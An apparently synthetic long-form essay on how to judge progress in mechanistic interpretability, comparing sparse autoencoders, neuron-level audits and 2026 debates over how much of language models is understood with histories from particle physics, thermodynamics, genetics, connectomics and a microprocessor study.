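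*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a fix that Ayonrinde helped develop, the MDL-SAE (MDL stands for minimum description length). An ordinary sparse autoencoder is penalized for its active entries, whatever the size of the dictionary. An MDL-SAE is penalized for the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. In the simplest code, naming one of 4,096 entries takes 12 bits, and naming one of 34 million takes about 25. One very specific entry from the larger dictionary then takes slightly more bits than two broad entries from the smaller one, so splitting now carries a penalty.

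According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this change avoided unwanted splitting, gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the explanation unique. Laudan would count three solved problems. Lakatos would give the change no credit for solving them, because researchers already knew about all three and designed it to remove them. He would give it credit if people could use the new entries to predict behaviour that nobody had expected.

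*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts the model to suit the dictionary, rather than the dictionary to suit the model. The model then usually predicts text better when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activations, though it does worse on a substantial number of tokens. In Laudan's terms, the repair solves an empirical problem but creates a conceptual one, since the dictionary now describes a slightly different model from the one people wanted to understand. (This conceptual problem doesn't arise if the developer deploys the adjusted model.) Changing the object to fit the theory looks like a pure case of absorbing a failure, but the adjusted models also did better on practical tasks that used the dictionary, and Lakatos might accept that as a new success.

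For feature absorption, the verdicts are reversed. Its discovery gave sparse autoencoders a new problem, so Laudan's balance got worse. But the explanation for absorption, that the sparsity penalty is lower when an entry for a specific feature also represents the broader feature it implies, leads to new predictions. If a dictionary has entries for "dog" and "poodle", the "dog" entry may well not activate on poodles. Researchers can check this on features nobody has examined yet, which is the kind of test Lakatos wanted.

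VPD, the method for taking apart a model's weights, changes the balance again. Laudan would not have counted splitting as an anomaly while no method could prevent it. Now that VPD has avoided it, splitting is an anomaly for ordinary sparse autoencoders, at least in small models, even though the autoencoders have not changed.

How VPD fares under Lakatos's test depends on what one takes the hard core to be. If the core is that activations are sums of dictionary directions, VPD belongs to a rival programme. If it is only that networks consist of interpretable parts, VPD is the latest revision of the same programme, and a fairly progressive one, since it led to the finding that circuits from looser tests may be too simple. There is no neutral way to settle which description is right, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could apply the same test to the same history and disagree.

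### Knowledge and understanding

Alexander Bird and Finnur Dellsén avoid some of these difficulties because they judge progress by what scientists gain rather than by the stock of problems. In *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), Bird argued that science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates. He thought true beliefs were not enough, so people who reached a series of truths through astrology and luck would not be making progress.

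On Bird's account, it does not matter how many questions a finding raises. Researchers made progress when they learned that a spelling entry misses "short", however much work that created, and when they learned that a toy network was probably not computing in superposition after all. But a laboratory that correctly labels another ten thousand features every month is also making progress by this standard, which is a problem for the account. Bird could reply that some knowledge is more significant, but then somebody has to judge how significant each piece of knowledge is.

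Dellsén's *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) proposed that science progresses when people understand more, meaning that they can correctly explain or predict more about something. One of Dellsén's examples is Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, as the result of collisions with molecules. This explanation increased understanding even though scientists did not yet have enough evidence to know that the molecular theory was true.

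By this standard, the ten thousand labels add nothing unless somebody can use them to explain or predict what the model does. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues could add a good deal, even if no language model works exactly like them, provided they help people get something right about real models.

But people can easily feel that they understand something when they don't. The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost her crown" would have satisfied anyone who had not run the stricter test. Dellsén's account therefore needs an independent way to check whether a satisfying explanation is correct.

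### What makes an explanation of a network good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to supply criteria for judging explanations. They start from the small group-operation networks, where two careful explanations contradicted each other and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them. They collect properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they call explanatory virtues, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Kuhn's list has accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which here means success on observations made after the explanation was proposed. Bayesian philosophers add precision, since an explanation that rules out more possibilities is more likely to be proved wrong if it is false, and others value general laws.

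The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god and still explain winter. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis has no parts that can be swapped this way, and it also implies that the seasons are reversed in Australia.

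Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An extra assumption has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. They suspect that sparse autoencoders do badly here. Some active entries have little effect on the model's output, so a person could change them and the explanation would work about as well as before.

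They also adapt the philosopher Samuel Schindler's measure of how ad hoc an excuse is. If someone rescues an explanation E by adding a hypothesis H, the measure is P(H) − P(H | E, B), where B is background knowledge, and a positive number means that H is ad hoc. Let H be "the dictionary was too small". Superposition allows for far more features than neurons, so it raises the probability of H, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.8. The measure is then −0.3, so H does not count as ad hoc, even though it can explain away any missing feature. Schindler's measure can identify excuses that a theory gives no reason to expect, but not a theory so loose that it makes a convenient excuse likely from the start.

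Circuit explanations have a different weakness. Each usually covers one behaviour, even when two circuits share parts, and few appeal to general laws about networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar complaint about cataloguing features, which they compare to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

*Evaluating Explanations* rates compact proofs highest among the methods it examines. A researcher uses an explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least some figure, then checks how close that figure is to the real accuracy and how much computation the proof takes. Running the model on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but it would take an enormous amount of computation and nobody would understand the model any better. With a good explanation, the researcher can prove a figure nearly as high with far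 less computation. When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

The virtues can conflict. A more accurate explanation is often less simple, and simplicity itself can mean few parts, as in ordinary sparse autoencoders, or few bits, as in MDL-SAEs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, but they accept that people with different purposes will weigh the virtues differently.

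Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct decomposition at all. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these as the real mechanism. Feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes a single true set of features. Without that assumption, coarser and finer dictionaries may suit different jobs, and researchers should judge each by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. They would then no longer need to ask how many features a model has, much as physicists stopped asking questions about the ether.

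They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the question of how many features a model has may really be two questions.

This pluralism is persuasive about splitting, but it could itself become an excuse. If every decomposition is good for something, no disagreement between two of them counts against the method. A researcher can guard against this by stating what a decomposition is for before seeing the results. Pluralism also doesn't solve the problem of absorption, because a person who wants to detect words that start with S needs a detector that fires on "short", whichever level of description they prefer.

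Questions can multiply while each becomes easier to test, and Williams and colleagues give an example from research on whether language models can introspect. Early studies measured only how accurate a model's reports about itself were. Philosophers objected that a model could infer accurate reports from the large amount of text about similar systems in its training data. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Lindsey later inserted states into a model's activations to test whether it would notice. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that Lindsey's results show that the model detected interference with its internal state, but not that it had direct access to what the inserted state was about.

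## What happened in other sciences whose questions multiplied?

Particle physicists had a similar experience from 1932 to 1962, as the number of known particles kept growing. *Classifying chemical elements and particles* compares particle physics in the early 1950s with chemistry before the periodic table. Physicists could measure each new particle's mass and charge, but they could not explain why these particles existed and not others.

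### A missing particle

In 1961, Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed the eightfold way, a classification that sorts particles into families of fixed sizes. One family has ten places, arranged in rows of four, three, two and one. Physicists already knew nine particles that filled the first three rows, so only the last place was empty. The particles in those rows had masses of about 1,238, 1,385 and 1,532 MeV, increasing by 147 MeV from one row to the next. The same increase would give the missing particle a mass of about 1,679 MeV. The classification also fixed its electric charge at −1 and a property called strangeness at −3.

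Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory took about 100,000 photographs of particle tracks and began searching them for this particle, the omega-minus. Barnes, Connolly and colleagues reported a single example in *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three* (1964). It had the predicted charge and strangeness, and its mass was 1,686 ± 12 MeV.

The same year, Gell-Mann and George Zweig separately explained the families by proposing that these particles are made of quarks, which they thought came in three kinds. Each member of the family of ten contains three quarks. Each row has one more heavy "strange" quark in place of an ordinary one than the row before, which accounts for the even steps in mass. The omega-minus has three strange quarks.

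This answer immediately raised another question, because quarks should obey a rule that forbids identical particles from sharing a state, yet the omega-minus seemed to contain three that did. According to *Insights and puzzles in particle physics* (2014), several groups suggested in 1965 that quarks have an additional property, which Gell-Mann later named colour. By 1972, colour had become the basis of quantum chromodynamics, the present theory of the force that holds quarks together. Many physicists doubted that quarks existed, since nobody had seen one, and *From Atoms to Quarks and Beyond* notes that Gell-Mann at first treated them as purely mathematical. *Energy loss and theoretical uncertainties in small quark-gluon plasmas* (2025) recounts that the strongest evidence came from experiments at Stanford, which scattered particles off protons and found point-like objects inside.

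Physicists still had plenty of questions after 1964, but they needed far fewer basic ingredients, and they had predicted the omega-minus's mass before anyone found it. A comparable result in interpretability would be a pattern among a model's known features that let researchers predict an unknown feature and what activates it, and then find it. The features for London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary come fairly close, but researchers expected them because the model could name the boroughs, not because of a pattern among the features already found.

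### Laws of heat before atoms

In thermodynamics, by contrast, useful laws came before knowledge of the parts. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures it works between. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − C/H of its heat into work, where H and C are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 450 kelvin (177 °C) and a condenser at 300 kelvin (27 °C) can turn no more than a third of its heat into work, whatever its design.

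Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, but his theory still gave correct predictions. In 1849, James Thomson used it to calculate that pressure should lower the freezing point of water by about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere, and his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, soon measured almost exactly that. Some prominent scientists doubted that atoms existed until experiments on Brownian motion persuaded them in the early twentieth century.

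This history supports Nanda and colleagues' pragmatic aim, because engineers could use Carnot's limit without knowing what heat was. They also knew exactly when it applied. A regularity about language models would be similarly useful if someone could state when it holds.

Such laws may be less useful for neural networks, though. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules of a few kinds, and molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so their individual differences average out. A network's weights are not interchangeable, because training set each one separately. People who worry about safety also care about the one response in a million that is dangerous, which a law about averages could miss.

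### Twelve thousand variants for height

Geneticists have made more progress in predicting traits than in explaining the mechanisms behind them. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare small DNA differences across many people to find those associated with a trait. Height is a convenient trait to study because it is easy to measure. In 2010, Lango Allen and colleagues reported 180 regions of the genome that together explained about 10% of the variation in height. Yengo and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants, which explained about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry. That is nearly everything that common variants can explain in this group.

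The variants lie in segments that cover about a fifth of the genome. They are denser near genes with a known role in growth, but a great many lie elsewhere. Boyle, Li and Pritchard had already offered an explanation in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017). They estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height, nearly all of them very slightly. Under their omnigenic model, a fairly small number of core genes affect a trait directly. Genes also regulate one another through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects the core genes. These other genes account for most of the inherited variation because they greatly outnumber the core ones.

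If this model is right, a researcher can correctly identify thousands of causes and learn very little from most of them about how a body grows. But the model is contested. Wray and colleagues argued in 2018 that common diseases are more complex than the idea of core genes implies.

The 12,111 variants explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in height among people of other ancestries. Yengo and colleagues think the underlying biology is similar. Many of the variants are probably markers that people tend to inherit along with a nearby variant that affects height, and how reliably the two occur together differs between populations.

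A sparse autoencoder's features could have both problems. A long list of them might predict a model's behaviour well on ordinary text without anyone understanding the mechanism, and the predictions might get worse on other kinds of text because some features are only correlated with the real cause. Researchers would have to test for each problem separately, since a high score on ordinary text doesn't rule out either.

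### The worm and the fly

Neuroscientists have tried to understand nervous systems by studying their parts. In 1986, White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* mentions that the map had a major gap in the nerve cord. Biologists have used the map to work out particular circuits, including some that connect sensation to movement. But according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, nobody can predict from the physical connections how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

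Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how poorly the worm's wiring diagram predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, collecting data on 23,433 pairs. They also simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Pairs with a larger simulated response tended to have a larger real one, but across all pairs the simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than a single average value would have. Agreement was still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength of every connection to fit their measurements.

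One cause was that the wiring diagram leaves out some signals. Neurons can also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse, the contact point that the diagram records. In mutant worms that largely lack this signalling, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the diagram.

Since 2024, researchers have had more success with fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming signals, which fade with time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the signal's strength, and the sending neuron's likely neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits, which left the researchers only one number to adjust.

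Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation triggered a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. With shuffled connection strengths, that motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies. The simulation had predicted that 11 of these types would make a fly extend the tube, and 10 of them did, along with 4 of the other 95. That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, although guessing "no" every time would have got 92.

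Earlier work had suggested that certain taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The simulation made the more surprising prediction that these neurons hold back feeding, but too weakly to stop it when the sugar signal is strong. Experiments on live flies confirmed both parts. Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions the researchers could test were correct, or 84% without the 106 types.

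They could also explain some of the failures. Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, whereas inhibiting a neuron in a real fly can allow others to fire. Like the worm's wiring diagram, the simulation also leaves out signalling outside synapses.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect motion by adjusting its 734 unknown parameters, without using any recordings of neural activity. Some of these cells respond more to light increasing and others to light decreasing. Taken together, the ten best networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types that experimenters had already classified. Networks with the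 correct wiring but random parameter values still predicted this preference, but they predicted poorly which cells respond to movement in a particular direction. Networks trained on the task without detailed wiring also gave poor predictions.

The fly and worm results are compatible because they come from different tests. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the pairs in the worm's head, while Shiu and colleagues mostly made yes-or-no predictions about two well-studied circuits. Still, both studies show how to test an account of a system's parts: use it to predict the effect of an intervention, carry out the intervention, and check whether failed predictions reveal something the account omits. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicts that six cell types help the fly see shapes, which gives experimenters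 more to check.

A neural network's files contain the strength and sign of every connection, and no chemicals drift between its units. Researchers therefore don't face the main obstacle to understanding the worm. But even complete information may not be enough if the methods for analysing it are poor.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its transistors (electrical switches) connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip and record the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors in their analysis.

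The "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording studied ten seconds of each game starting up.

Electrical engineering students learn a satisfying explanation of how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other units such as the one that does arithmetic. It stores the result, often in a small memory called a register, and fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead someone to this description.

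| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as ones that hold a state and ones that mostly invert a signal | Physically, there is only one type of transistor. |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stop every game, 200 stop two games and 186 stop only one | The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game. |
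| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seem strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples that Jonas and Kording show have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. |
| Look for transistors that switch together, in a sample of 64 | Most pairs look nearly independent, but the group as a whole does not | The interactions are very simple, although the statistics resemble those of real neurons. |
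| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation. |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall. |
| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing | These signals are real, but finding them gives little idea of how the chip processes information. |

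Most of these results are accurate measurements. Disabling any one of those 186 transistors stops one game and not the other two. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". A game may fail because its start-up happens to need an addition that the other two don't, and a fourth game might need that addition too.

Interpretability researchers use methods similar to several of these. Ablation is like disabling transistors, and naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it is like comparing transistors with pixels. Probing resembles matching the six patterns to known signals, and dictionary learning also tries to summarise a lot of activity with simpler parts. Jonas and Kording's results are therefore a warning about any label based only on what activates a part or what breaks without it.

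Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study doesn't show that the methods could never work. They wrote that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. If the chip only added numbers, the failures would probably point to the adder. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by choosing any prompt and changing one word at a time. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, since someone who expects a processor to contain adders can search for them. The study used fairly simple versions of the methods, and Jonas and Kording cautioned against generalising from processors to brains.

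They mainly recommended trying a method on a complicated system that people already understand before relying on it to study one they don't. Toy networks and language models with a planted behaviour serve this purpose in interpretability, within the limits already described.

### Large fields and settled ideas

Jonas and Kording mostly used methods taught in graduate courses, so experts had already widely accepted them. Such agreement can be a sign of convergence, but experts can also agree for reasons that have less to do with the evidence.

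Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. For each subject, they calculated the correlation between the order of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and their order in the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for a subject that published 1,000 papers in a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000.

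New papers also had less influence in large fields. Chu and Evans measured whether later researchers cited a paper instead of the work it built on, which would suggest that the paper had displaced that work. About 49% of papers were disruptive in this sense when a field published 1,000 a year, and 13% when it published 100,000.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge a new one by its relation to famous ones, so its writers have to present it as an extension of those. And when many new ideas arrive at once, readers divide their attention among them, and none spreads through the whole field.

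The evidence is correlational, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider whether a small field might explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas and then grow because of them. The leading papers would then stop changing because the field had succeeded. Molecular biology's most-cited paper, published in 1976, had held first place every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans agree that nobody would call that field stagnant.

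Interpretability has had the opposite pattern so far. Its researchers have moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, and some have since moved to pieces of weight matrices or back to neurons. This turnover shows that the field isn't stuck on an early idea, but not that it is converging. If everybody settled on one method next year, an outsider would still need to know whether researchers chose it because it made better predictions or because newcomers had to cite it.

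### Do complex systems resist explanation by parts?

The case against explaining neural networks from the bottom up draws on several of these sciences. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that large AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that a few parts don't have. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the activity of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should likewise start with patterns across the whole system.

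They also argue that any short explanation of a large model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

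The third part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is the field's record. One older technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values and found that the highlights barely changed, so the technique revealed little about what the network had learned. In 2021, others saw a clear pattern in the sentences that strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from this research have been "roughly nonexistent".

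The argument from size shows that a complete explanation can't be short enough for one person to hold in mind. It is weaker against an explanation that answers one question. Nobody can remember what all of the chip's 3,510 transistors are doing, but an engineer can explain how the chip adds two numbers without mentioning most of them, and can look up the rest when something goes wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons, for instance to make a model more honest. The point about unusual cases counts against this method too, because a direction labelled "honesty" is a very short summary of a very large system and could fail on rare inputs. Such a summary can mislead, as with Hewitt's steering vectors, which did different things at different strengths.

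Anthropic's later repair of its safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a useful result from studying a model's internals, so "roughly nonexistent" now looks like too harsh a description of the record. But the repair relied on a direction across many neurons, the kind of unit Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so it also supports their preferred approach.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered sceptics of this kind, though without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts pointed out that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things, and biologists have not given up. Potts allowed that current methods might fail and saw this as a reason to look for better ones.

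Researchers with a model's weights have much better access to it than Randi and colleagues had to the worm's neurons. The worm study needed 113 animals, could measure only two-thirds of the possible pairs of neurons in the head, and found that the same neuron often responded differently to the same stimulation. In a model, a researcher can read every activation, change any of them, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but a researcher can fix those random choices too.

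We only partly designed neural networks ourselves, however, because training produced the weights, much as evolution produced the fly's brain, with no documentation. Engineers designed the 6502 chip as a hierarchy of named units, but nobody knows whether a language model has a comparable hierarchy, so in this respect a network is more like the fly's brain than the chip. Other parts of a network can also take over when a researcher disables one, as happens in brains.

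Jonas and Kording had every advantage that Potts lists. The chip they studied was closed and deterministic, people had designed all of it, and they could record everything it did. Their methods still failed to show how it works. Complete access lets researchers check an explanation much more thoroughly than a biologist could, but they still have to come up with one.

Models in use are also less closed than models in a laboratory. An AI agent that searches the web and runs programs takes in text its developer has never seen, and its next step depends on that text. If the developer saves all of the text, they can replay the run and look inside the model at each step. Before the run, they have to rely on an explanation that holds for inputs nobody has tried.

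## How much of a language model is understood today?

Two researchers gave very different answers to this question in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models and objected that Cammarata's essay gives outsiders an unrealistic view of the field.

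*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, includes Hilton's figure and two other doubtful reactions. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He now thinks the neuron from *Zoom In* that responded to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

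### Where the 90% comes from

A neuron in the photograph network could output only zero or a positive number. In Qwen3-32B and most other recent language models, an activation can also be negative. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero. The first sum works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second sum sets the sign. The neuron multiplies its activation by a third list of weights, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation pushes the residual stream along w, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. These two sides are called the neuron's poles, and they can have different functions. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap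 found adds "John" to the output at its negative pole.

In Cammarata's preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata also warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It has several related jobs if weak activations count, and one if they don't. The auditing tool also makes mistakes. It listed some unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about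 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### What counts as one job

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active on two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. It can be hard to tell whether two concepts are distinct. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and sees it as one function with offshoots, but someone who saw only that the neuron detects "iy" and "do it yourself" might well count two separate functions.

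The V shape raises the same problem. It is a plausible link between cat faces and the fronts of cars, but people can find something in common between almost any two objects if they look. A stricter test would show the network V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car, as well as cat faces photographed so that the V disappears. If the neuron responded to the V shapes but not to those faces, the explanation would rest on more than a resemblance people noticed afterwards.

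Cammarata has better evidence from retraining InceptionV1, an image network. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. He kept the model size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and he judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated things together as superposition would suggest.

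The language-model figure of 90% is much higher than the results from 2023, but they aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the measures have all changed. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The 2023 studies measured how well an explanation fits a neuron, while the new audit counts how many jobs the neuron has. These numbers don't show how much each change contributed to the rise from 1.7% to 90%. Rerunning the 2023 scoring on Qwen3-32B, or the new audit on the old models, would help separate the effects.

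### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The paper studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

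The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them in each layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 most strongly activated (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. The 320 differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without the other neurons. If weak activations matter little, a researcher has some justification for leaving them out of a description.

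To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

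They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that had the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
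- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

This is much better evidence than a label that merely sounds right. But the first test is fairly easy to pass. Someone given the description "Colorado" could pick out passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded to the entire Rocky Mountains. The simulation is harder to pass by luck, but it covers only strong activations. Text that excites a neuron shows that the description names something the neuron responds to, but the neuron may respond to other things too.

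A label can also describe a neuron's inputs correctly but miss what the neuron does. For example, the automated description of Shone and Dunlap's neuron does not mention "John", the word the neuron adds. Tigges and colleagues reduce this risk by tracing how later parts of the model use a neuron's output.

### A smaller share and a larger number

The result for 320 neurons came from one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

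In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
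|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports an optimistic reading of the experiment and the rising number a pessimistic one, but the number matters more to a person trying to follow the computation. At one label per second, reading the labels for a single token would take about four hours for 14,000 neurons and more than three days, without sleep, for 286,000. A question about one output may involve far fewer neurons, since researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

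Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left all 512 of the shared expert's neurons on, and counting them raises the figure to 18%, or 832 neurons out of 4,608. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the neurons together and kept the strongest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. Each of the three figures is correct for its own way of counting.

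The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Expert neurons seem selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's grouping. They have not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

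### Concepts that no single neuron holds

Other researchers have found support for neurons as a unit of analysis by studying transcoders, which were meant to improve on neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, nearly half of the active features closely matched a single neuron in the direction they read, the direction they wrote and when they were active. The strongest neuron activations explained most of what the MLP blocks compute, and people could interpret them about as well as the transcoders' features.

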